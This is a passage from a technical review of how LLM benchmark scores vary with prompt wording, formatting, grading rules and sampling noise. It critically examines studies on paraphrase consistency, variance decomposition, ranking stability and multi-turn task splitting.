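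Such changes still matter to users, since a false answer can do more harm than an admission of ignorance. But they aren't evidence that a model knows an answer and sometimes fails to retrieve it, which is how Faghih and colleagues interpret much of the instability. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by reporting the three kinds of change separately. In the maths benchmarks, every mismatch involves a correct answer. Mismatch rates ranged from 2.7 to 17.7 percent on GSM8K and from 4.1 to 23.3 percent on MATH-500, and the smallest Qwen 3 model had the highest rate on both.

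A model can also score well on stability by rarely answering. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 95.9 percent of the SimpleQA questions and had a mismatch rate of 2.6 percent. The smallest Qwen 3 model declined 90.3 percent and had a mismatch rate of 9.1 percent. With its reasoning mode on, it declined 38.2 percent, and its mismatch rate rose to 28.4 percent.

Reasoning improved consistency on average across the study's four benchmarks, but not in every case. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B's mismatch rate fell from 15.7 to 8.0 percent on TruthfulQA but rose from 16.3 to 20.2 percent on SimpleQA.

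### At least one wording, or every wording

GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on SimpleQA was 25.0 percent, and its any-wording accuracy was 49.2 percent. Adding wordings can never raise strict accuracy or lower any-wording accuracy. The filters leave some questions in a benchmark with more paraphrases than others, and the strict standard is harder to meet on those with more.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) address this in a follow-up study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, by fixing the number of wordings. Their Reliable@k is the probability that a model answers correctly in all of k randomly chosen wordings, and Access@k is the probability that it does so in at least one. The formulas are the same as for pass^k and pass@k, with wordings in place of repeated runs. A question answered correctly in nine of ten wordings counts as wrong under strict accuracy, but its Reliable@5 is 126/252,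 or 50 percent, and its Access@5 is 100 percent.

For k = 2, the two measures always add up to twice the average accuracy, since

1 − (1 − a)² + a² = 2a

where a is the share of wordings that a model answers correctly. If two models have the same average, any lead in Reliable@2 must therefore come with an equal deficit in Access@2.

The follow-up study compared 118 pairs of models whose average accuracies were within two points of each other. In 53 percent of the pairs, one model did better on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. The trade-off makes many of these reversals inevitable when models are nearly tied, so their number alone is weak evidence of an important difference. But in 11 pairs, the models differed by more than two points on both measures. The largest difference was on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, where Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical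 averages. Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed and 9.3 points behind when only one had to.

Measuring variance across paraphrases doesn't have to take more compute than an ordinary benchmark run. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, Faghih and colleagues found that testing two wordings of half the questions usually estimated average accuracy, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within five points. The method was less dependable on the two smaller benchmarks.

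### Does one correct answer show knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues treat any-wording accuracy as an approximate upper limit on what a model knows. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess a free-form answer correctly by chance. A model asked for a capital city, for example, would have thousands of names to choose from.

This argument is weaker if the model has already narrowed the possibilities. A model that guesses evenly among three candidates, one of them correct, would give the right answer at least once in eight independent tries 96 percent of the time. Such a model has some relevant information, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which reply to trust. On SimpleQA, majority voting gained GPT-4.1 only one more correct answer across 1,040 questions.

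The researchers also tried to recover this knowledge through self-paraphrasing. They instructed a model to write several paraphrases of a question, use them to work out what the user wanted, and then give a single answer. On a subset of SimpleQA, the share of correct answers rose for six of the seven models.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
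| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

The main effect on most of these models was that they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose by about 3 percentage points, while its share of incorrect answers rose by nearly 29. Only GPT-4.1 answered more questions correctly without a substantial rise in errors. GPT-4o attempted fewer questions and was the only model whose share of correct answers fell, but a larger share of its attempted answers were right.

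The results therefore don't show that self-paraphrasing recovers hidden knowledge. An instruction to guess more often might produce a similar pattern, and comparing the two would be a useful test.

### Separating wording from run-to-run noise

The measures described so far count disagreements between wordings, but they don't show how many would have occurred if the wording had stayed the same. To estimate that, an evaluator has to run each wording several times and separate the variance between wordings from the variance between runs of the same wording.

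Suppose a question has five wordings, and a model's true success rates on them are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The average is 0.7. If each answer scores 1 when correct and 0 when incorrect, the variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen wording is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For m wordings with success rates pⱼ and average p̄, this total divides exactly into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/m) Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + (1/m) Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̄)²

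The first part is run-to-run noise, and the second is paraphrase variance.

| Wording | Success rate | Run-to-run noise, p(1 − p) | Squared distance from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.118 | 0.092 |

Wording accounts for 0.092 of the total variance of 0.21, or 44 percent. The other 0.118 would remain even if every user worded the question the same way, provided that wording was typical of the five paraphrases.

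Benchmark scores also vary between questions, because some are harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "data variance" from the "prediction variance" between repeated answers to the same question. When each question has several wordings, paraphrase variance becomes a third component.

The calculation assumes that all the wordings measure the same thing. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), this requires the variants to have the same task or grading rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. If one wording asks for a single word and another for an explanation, the difference in format will appear as paraphrase variance. How much the scoring method itself contributes to the variance is disputed.

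### Why too few runs exaggerate the effect of wording

An evaluator has to estimate each wording's success rate from a limited number of runs, and random errors make these estimates more spread out than the true rates. For example, if two wordings both have a true rate of 0.7 and each is run twice, one might succeed both times and the other only once. The estimated rates would then be 1.0 and 0.5, although the wording made no difference.

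If an evaluator puts estimated rates into the formula for the five wordings above, the expected results are as follows.

| Runs per wording | Apparent run-to-run noise | Apparent paraphrase variance | Apparent share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.186 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.139 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.111 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.101 | 49% |
| True values | 0.118 | 0.092 | 44% |

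With one run per wording, every estimated rate is 0 or 1, so the noise appears to be zero and all the variance appears to come from wording. With two or more runs per wording, the evaluator can correct both estimates. Multiplying the apparent noise by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs per wording, gives an unbiased estimate of the true noise. The apparent paraphrase variance is too large by (1 − 1/m)/n times the true noise, where m is the number of wordings, so the evaluator subtracts that amount. In the two-run case, the corrected noise is 0.059 × 2 = 0.118, and the corrected paraphrase variance is 0.139 − 0.4 × 0.118 = 0.092.

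The corrected estimate can be negative when wording has little effect. Averages across questions should include these negative values, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upwards again.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) divide the variance in a model's performance into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. They report that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in some models' performance. Because they ran each version only once, they describe the variance between versions as an upper limit on the variance due to the changes alone.

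Besides paraphrasing prompts, Romanou and colleagues introduce typing errors, split words and add strings of special characters before or after the prompt. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change, such as a typing error, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points, while the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. They suggest that the mild effect of paraphrases on most models may mean that the models are robust to rewording, or that the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, use more standard language that is easier for a model to process. The second explanation could apply to any study that uses a model to write its paraphrases.

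Ignoring run-to-run noise causes larger errors for some measures than for others. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that the choice of prompt accounted for 36.4 percent of the variance in the quality of responses, while differences between repeated samples accounted for 10.6 percent. For the quantity of responses, the choice of prompt accounted for 4.2 percent of the variance and differences between repeated samples for 33.7 percent. With only one sample per prompt, the researchers could have mistaken much of the variation in quantity for an effect of the prompt.

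### Comparing repeated runs with reworded prompts

An experiment in the follow-up by Faghih and colleagues separates variation caused by rewording from variation caused by random sampling. Four models answered about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K at a temperature of 0.7. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times. The researchers then compared how often two answers differed in correctness when the wording was the same and when it was different.

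Answers disagreed more often across different wordings than for the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model answered about 1 percent of questions correctly and so had little room to vary. On TruthfulQA, Qwen 3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6 percent of the time for the same wording and 17.2 percent for different wordings.

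We can estimate the variance split from these two rates. Two answers to a wording with success rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single answer, so run-to-run noise is half of 6.6 percent, or 0.033. Paraphrase variance is half of the difference between the two rates, or 0.053. Wording therefore accounts for about 62 percent of the variation within questions for this model and benchmark. The same subtraction can detect a version change, with dates in place of wordings.

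Trying five wordings once each, rather than one wording five times, raised the chance that at least one attempt would succeed by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five would succeed by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A test that repeats one prompt will therefore tend to overestimate how often a model succeeds for all of several users who phrase the same request differently.

This comparison is still necessary with deterministic decoding. When the researchers repeated the GSM8K test with random sampling off, 1.2 to 2.3 percent of the answers to paraphrases changed between correct and incorrect because of the arithmetic effects that remain at temperature 0. For strong models, this is a large part of the total. GPT-4.1-mini changed its result on 1.0 percent of the original GSM8K questions between two identical runs. In the earlier study, its mismatch rate on GSM8K was only 1.4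 percent after the stricter check of the paraphrases, so noise could explain much of the remaining mismatch.

### Measuring distance between free-text answers

Many requests have no single correct answer that a grader could check. For these, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, propose a measure called Prompt-Based Semantic Shift (PBSS). It uses a sentence-embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. If u and v are the lists for a model's replies to two versions of a request, the distance between the replies is

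D = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and increases as they diverge. PBSS is the average distance over all pairs of wordings.

The researchers tested nine models on ten tasks, such as explaining blurred boundaries in an MRI scan or justifying an expense claim. The average distance was 0.42 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.45 for Llama 2 7B and 0.65 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older model. The models ranked similarly with three embedding models.

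These distances include run-to-run noise. PBSS sets the distance between a prompt and itself to zero instead of measuring the distance between two replies to it. The experiments used temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3, and at 1.3 two replies to the same prompt could differ considerably. Without a measurement of that difference, nobody can tell how much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.42 is due to wording.

Some of the rewordings also ask for different replies. One example in the paper pairs a request for a brief explanation of a scan for a junior physician with a request to "walk me through this scan" as a medical trainee. A short summary would suit the first request, and a longer, step-by-step explanation would suit the second. Other rewordings deliberately change the tone or place the task in a new scenario. A model that adapts its reply to the request will get a higher PBSS score, even if the facts stay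 the same.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that PBSS measures how models express themselves rather than what they say, yet they connect high scores with the danger of misdiagnosis, which depends on content. A reply may have a large embedding distance because it is longer, friendlier or in a different order. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a long reply could be dangerous but barely alter the embedding. PBSS also can't distinguish a consistently good model from one that gives the same generic reply to every version of a request.

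To correct the first problem, the evaluator could run each prompt several times and subtract the average distance between replies to the same prompt from the average distance between replies to different paraphrases. To detect changes in content, the evaluator could break each reply into claims and use an entailment model to check whether the other replies support or contradict them. A changed dose would then count as a contradiction, but a friendlier tone would not.

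## How much of the variance belongs to the model

Removing run-to-run noise leaves the variation due to wording, but the model may not be responsible for all of it. A new wording can prompt a correct answer in a form the grader doesn't recognise. The paraphrase may ask a slightly different question, the model may have learned the original wording in training, or the question may be so ambiguous that people's answers would vary too. Researchers disagree about how much sensitivity remains after allowing for these explanations.

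### Large swings from small changes

The largest figures come from changes in formatting rather than paraphrasing. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt and varied only its punctuation, spacing, capitalization and option labels, so that "Answer:" might become "ANSWER -". They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks in which the model chooses from fixed options, with one or five solved examples in each prompt. For each task they measured the spread, the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but Llama 2 13B reached 76 points on one task. In a search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

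These models date from 2023 or earlier. A spread is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats, so it grows as the evaluator tries more formats. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of ten formats are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average. A spread of 7.5 points then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) of NVIDIA tested nine open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They used ten prompts that worded the instructions differently but kept the questions the same. The abstract reports accuracy changes of up to 10 percent, while the results section gives a range of 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model, after excluding one prompt that sharply lowered every model's score.

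That prompt told the model to reply with only a single letter, but also to finish with the phrase "The best answer is" and the letter. The scoring program searched only for that phrase, so a reply of just "F" would have received no credit. The prompt also discouraged the model from working through the problem first. Nalbandyan and colleagues call the drop curious and don't identify its cause. Four of the other prompts mention step-by-step reasoning and five don't, so some of the range among those nine probably reflects how much reasoning the model did.

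In a separate test, the researchers kept one prompt and changed only the random seed, at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows the percentage of pairs of runs in which a model gave the same answer.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, ten prompts | MMLU-Pro, five seeds | MATH, ten prompts | MATH, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.8% | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Mistral Large | 70.2% | 76.0% | 69.7% | 68.6% |
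| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9% | 54.4% | 46.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.1% | 92.5% | 58.3% | 68.3% |

For the first three models, a new seed changed nearly as many answers as a new prompt on MMLU-Pro, and slightly more on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The comparison is rough because the prompt test apparently used no random sampling, but it suggests that these models' answers to many questions are so finely balanced that almost any disturbance can change them. Qwen2 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro, by contrast, hardly depended on the seed, but about half of them changed between prompts.

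### A correct answer in the wrong form

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that grading methods create much of the apparent sensitivity. Suppose the reference answer is "50 years", and a model replies "50 years" under one set of instructions and "Fifty years" under another. A program that requires an exact match marks only the first reply correct, and the difference counts as a flip even though the two replies mean the same thing.

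A common alternative, word-level F1, gives partial credit. It combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. Both shares are one half for "Fifty years", so the score falls from 1 to 0.5.

Multiple-choice tests often use likelihood scoring, in which a program looks up the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and takes the most probable option as the model's choice. This can fail if the instructions require the reply to open with something other than the option. For example, one of Hua and colleagues' prompts requires the reply to begin "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction will put most of its probability on "I", so the program will compare the small probabilities left over for the options.

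The team tested seven models, none newer than April 2025, on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. They graded the answers both by the usual rules and with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25 to 90 percent under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 0.17, or 17 points, with the judge, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so 0.17 is probably a misprint for 0.017.

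Rules can give scores about as stable as a judge's when they recognise equivalent answers, as they did on MATH, where a program matches equivalent expressions. The judge also helped with an older model, reducing the standard deviation for Llama 2 7B from 14.1 to 1.8 points. Sclar and colleagues used likelihood scoring for their main results on the same family of models. Their alternative, which checks whether the reply begins with the expected answer, gave even larger spreads. Neither method credits a correct answer in an unexpected form, so the 76-point swing may reflect the scoring more than the model's knowledge.

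Likelihood scores also depend on how the answer options are phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a method that scores several phrasings of each option and keeps the most probable. The method narrowed the gap between scores on English and Spanish versions of the same tests in four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

Scoring can also make a model look more stable than it is. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and took the most probable token as the answer. Six of the weakest models have almost identical accuracies on every benchmark, between 22 and 27 percent. We would expect this if each of them chose the same option number regardless of the question, which would also make its answers perfectly consistent across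 paraphrases.

An evaluator can isolate the effect of scoring by storing the replies and grading them twice, once with the original rule and once with a judge model or a person. If a grade flips between paraphrases under the rule but not in the second grading, the flip came from the rule.

### What better grading leaves

Hua and colleagues also had three students grade the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions of the instructions. The students' majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. The table gives the share of questions on which all 12 replies were correct or all 12 were incorrect.

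| Benchmark | Model | Same result in all 12 versions |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

The researchers take the overall figure as evidence that the instructions have minimal effect on correctness, but it also means that 27 percent of the questions had at least one flip when people graded the answers. Lunardi and colleagues, who consider models fragile, found that the average model gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 percent of questions across six wordings. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts changes in correctness and the other changes in the option chosen. Even so, both sides report about the same amount of instability.

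Much of their disagreement is about whether to look at average accuracy or individual answers. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of only half a point, yet its answers to 14 percent of the questions in the students' sample changed between correct and incorrect. The gains and losses cancelled out, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Hua and colleagues have good evidence that poor grading exaggerates changes in average accuracy, but much weaker evidence that individual answers are stable.

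The students' experiment also provides little evidence about rewording questions, because their SimpleQA prompts only added a sentence of encouragement before the question, such as a request to "channel your inner detective". When Faghih and colleagues reworded the SimpleQA questions themselves, at least 29.7 percent of GPT-4.1's paraphrase sets contained conflicting labels, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4.1-mini in the students' sample. The models and labels differ, but rewording the question seems to have a larger effect than adding a sentence before it.

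Some flips have nothing to do with format. In an example from Nalbandyan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B was asked who was on the 500-dollar bill. It answered William McKinley under one prompt and Benjamin Franklin under another, and both replies used the required phrase.

Tests of systems that interpret medical images show the same contrast between averages and individual answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports no detectable change in accuracy when researchers reworded questions about pathology slides, but the four systems changed their answers on 8 to 23 percent of the items. The most stable system, SlideChat, changed a quarter of its answers when only an introductory sentence varied. It was also about as accurate without the slide as with it, so it probably relied heavily on the text.

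In *PSF-Med* (2026), flip rates on questions about medical images differed 11-fold between models on the same benchmark, even after a judge had filtered the paraphrases. On 500 questions selected for producing the most flips across models, GPT-5-mini's rate was 19.3 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 22.8 percent, so typical questions would give lower rates.

### Paraphrases that change the question

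Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions and didn't check them by hand. They offer two indirect checks. Average accuracy was 54 percent on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, and models gave more distinct answers as wordings were added. Neither result shows that the paraphrases kept the questions' meaning. The number of distinct answers can't fall with more wordings, and faulty paraphrases would raise it too.

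*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) compares two paraphrasers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which each rewrote about 31,600 multiple-choice questions. Choi tested Llama 3.1 8B on the original questions and both sets of rewrites, with the options in eight different orders.

| Wording | Accuracy, general knowledge | Accuracy, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5% | 59.7% |
| Claude's paraphrase | 79.2% | 58.2% |
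| Gemini's paraphrase | 77.0% | 53.8% |

If Choi had used only Gemini to paraphrase the questions, rewording would seem to lower the model's maths score by 5.9 points. With only Claude, the drop would have been 1.5 points. The model and the original questions are the same, so the 4.4-point gap comes from the paraphrases, perhaps because one set contains more errors or is harder to read. Choi also gave both paraphrasers the correct answer to each question, which may have helped them preserve the meaning but could also have led them to write questions that hint at the answer.

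Even careful human paraphrases can change a task. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, asked ten models to describe an imaginary creature from another planet. Three other models scored each description from 0 to 10 according to how many of the creature's features, such as symmetry or way of moving, differ from those typical of Earth's animals. The baseline prompt asks for "a creature that lives on an alien planet", and one of five handwritten rewordings asks for "an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth". All ten models scored higher with this rewording, by an average of 2.4 points.

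Replacing "creature" with "organism" in a prompt can change the task, because "organism" covers plants, fungi and microbes, while "creature" usually suggests an animal. People would probably also describe stranger things if asked for an organism. When a rewording moves every model in the same direction, a change in the task is the more likely explanation. The models are probably responsible for more of the difference if the rewording helps some and harms others.

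Evaluators can reduce this problem by using several independent paraphrasers and having people check a sample of the results. They must remove faulty paraphrases without seeing the tested models' answers, since discarding the wordings that caused flips would hide the instability the test is meant to measure. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) followed this rule in a test of practical dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It dropped a rewrite if either of two judges rejected it, and ran each remaining one four times. Across 262 pairs of prompts, it found no statistically reliable shift in the average choices of four models.

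### Wordings the model has seen before

Benchmark questions are often available online, so a model may have been trained on their exact wording. If it has memorised the answer to that wording, it should do better on the original than on a paraphrase.

For each model and benchmark, Lunardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random mixtures of the wordings and calculated the accuracy on each. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on the middle half of these mixtures, five scored within that range and one scored lower. Such a lopsided result is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that accuracy fell much on the reworded questions. The test contains about 14,000 questions. If a fifth of them were equally likely to be right or wrong depending on the wording, the accuracies of the mixtures would have a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points, so a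 model that lost a quarter of a point would be among the 28.

The researchers suggest that memorisation may explain the decline, pointing out that more models did better on the original wording in older benchmarks. But the correlation with the benchmarks' release dates was only −0.33, and with six benchmarks its magnitude would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Paraphrasing errors would also lower accuracy. In Choi's data, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on Claude's paraphrases of general-knowledge questions than on the originals, which is hard to explain if memorised wording gave the originals a large advantage.

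*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a direct test of six models on 100 MMLU questions at temperature 0. The researchers expected memorisation to lower accuracy after rewording. GPT-4o's accuracy instead rose from 58.8 to 67.7 percent on the paraphrases, and was 59.4 percent on versions that referred to the subject indirectly. The rise may be due to chance. If 25 answers had changed between correct and incorrect, a net gain of nine would mean 17 improvements and eight losses. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, happens about 11 percent of the time when gains and losses are equally likely.

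To isolate the effect of memorised wording, an evaluator can write new questions that resemble the public ones and give both sets to the same paraphraser. Paraphrasing errors should lower accuracy by about the same amount in each set. If accuracy falls further on the public questions, the difference is evidence that the model had an advantage on their original wording.

### Questions that people would also answer differently

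Some questions have more than one reasonable reading. "How long is the flight from London to New York?" could be about hours or miles, but "How far is the flight?" is only about miles. If a model answers the first question in hours and the second in miles, each answer fits its question.

Lunardi and colleagues found the lowest consistency on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, and RACE, which comes from English reading exams in schools. They suggest that these questions may be more complex and ambiguous, but they didn't test this.

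The evaluator needs a control group of people who answer the same wordings. If each person sees only one wording, the evaluator can subtract ordinary disagreement between people from the variation across wordings, as with repeated runs of a model. A wording that changes people's answers as much as the model's isn't evidence of a fault in the model. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen recruited 100 people for the baseline version of their creature task but didn't give them the rewordings, so their study doesn't establish whether people respond to "organism" as the models do.

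### Effects on rankings

Even if rewording changes every model's score, it may not change how the models rank. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at least 95 percent of pairs kept their order, ignoring ties. The other studies used Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. Both measures equal 1 for identical rankings, but Spearman's is usually higher when the rankings differ.

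| Study and test | Models | Wording changed | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues, six benchmarks | 34 | Question | Above 0.9 (Kendall) |
| Hua and colleagues, ARC-Challenge, likelihood | 4 | Instructions | 0.30 (Spearman) |
| Hua and colleagues, ARC-Challenge, judge | 4 | Instructions | 0.92 (Spearman) |
| Hua and colleagues, GPQA Diamond, judge | 4 | Instructions | 0.50 (Spearman) |
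| Hua and colleagues, GPQA Diamond, judge | 7 | Instructions | 0.90 (Spearman) |
| Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen | 10 | Whole prompt | 0.58 to 0.97, median 0.75 (Spearman) |

How much a ranking changes with the wording of the prompt depends on which models are compared. On GPQA Diamond, a small set of graduate-level science questions, four open-weight models of similar size often changed places. Adding three stronger commercial models raised agreement between the rankings from 0.50 to 0.90, because almost any wording will rank a strong model above a weak one. Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models with average accuracies from 24 to 87 percent, so most pairs were far apart. They also compared the original ranking with one based on each model's median over 1,000 mixtures of wordings, which removes most of the variation that a single new wording would cause.

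Close comparisons between models are less reliable. Sclar and colleagues looked at cases in which either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led the other by at least two points in one prompt format. With a different format, the trailing model led by at least two points 14 percent of the time.

*AlienBench* has the most recent evidence, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 depending on the wording, and Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Only one of the 15 pairs of wordings reached a correlation of 0.9, the standard Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen had set for a stable ranking. In that pair, the new version just dropped the instruction to imagine and asked for a description of "a creature that lives on another planet".

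The researchers acknowledge that sampling noise may have lowered the correlations, since each model wrote only ten descriptions per rewording. We can estimate this effect from the baseline condition, where the variance between descriptions by the same model averaged about 3.1. The mean of ten descriptions then has an error variance of about 0.31. The true variance between models was about 1.65, so two separate sets of ten descriptions from the same prompt would have a correlation of about 1.65 / (1.65 + 0.31), or 0.84. The median correlation between different wordings was only a little lower, at 0.75. Rewording probably does change the rankings, particularly in the pairs with correlations near 0.58, but much of the apparent disagreement would occur without it.

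### Training models to be consistent

If some of the variance belongs to the model, training might reduce it. Choi fine-tuned three small models on pairs of differently worded questions. The training prompt contained instructions to rephrase each question, check that the same option was still correct, and then answer.

Choi measured consistency with a score called XParaCon, which is based on the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average of these standard deviations, so an increase of 1 means that the average has halved. The table converts the scores back into standard deviations, in percentage points.

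| Model and subject | XParaCon | Average standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 2.186 → 2.629 | 22.0 → 16.2 | 78.1% → 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 1.924 → 2.316 | 26.4 → 20.1 | 73.8% → 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 2.663 → 2.854 | 15.8 → 13.8 | 69.7% → 73.5% |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 2.728 → 2.617 | 15.1 → 16.3 | 34.4% → 40.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 2.848 → 2.920 | 13.9 → 13.2 | 80.2% → 82.1% |
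| Qwen3 4B, maths | 4.489 → 4.856 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 94.2% → 95.1% |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases. In maths, however, Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent but less accurate, and Mistral 7B became more accurate but less consistent. Choi describes the trained models as comparable to much larger ones. This is true of Qwen3 4B in maths, but on general knowledge Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.219 without the special training, well above the trained 8B model's 2.629.

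The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from training, because the prompt also changed and might have improved consistency on its own. Choi tested the original models with an ordinary prompt and the trained models with a prompt to restate the question. For general knowledge, the ordinary prompt also had the model answer before giving its reasoning, whereas the new one had it write a paraphrase first.

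The choice of questions also favours Llama 3.1 8B. Choi kept only questions that this model answered correctly in all eight option orders for one or two of the three wordings, but not for all three. Its original score therefore comes from questions on which it was already inconsistent. Any change to its answers, even a random one, would tend to make it look more consistent on these questions. Llama 3.1 8B improved more than the other two models on general knowledge, as this would predict. A fairer test would give the original and trained models the same prompt and use questions chosen without reference to any tested model's answers.

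## The same task given in one turn and in several

Benchmarks give a model all the details of a task in one message. Users often make a request first and add details after seeing a reply. A paired design measures the effect of this difference by giving the model the same information once in a single message and once piece by piece over several turns, then comparing the scores. The task, the correct answer and the grading rule stay the same, so a consistent gap must come from how the information is given.

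Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind.

### A maths problem in five messages

One of the problems comes from GSM8K. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

The researchers split this problem into five short messages, which they call shards. The first message asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting arrives will probably give three hours, and will then have to revise its answer.

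To produce shards in bulk, the researchers used GPT-4o to divide each instruction into small pieces of information and rewrite them as messages that make sense in any order after the opening one. They discarded instructions if presenting all their shards together led to scores below 80 percent of those for the original text. They checked and edited the rest by hand, which left 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents, with citations to them. Answers to the first four tasks are right or wrong, while captions and summaries receive a score from 0 to 100.

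GPT-4o-mini plays the user in most of these conversations. It is given all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best, and rewords it to fit the conversation. It reveals at most one shard per turn. When the tested model proposes an answer, a program extracts and grades it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or no shards remain.

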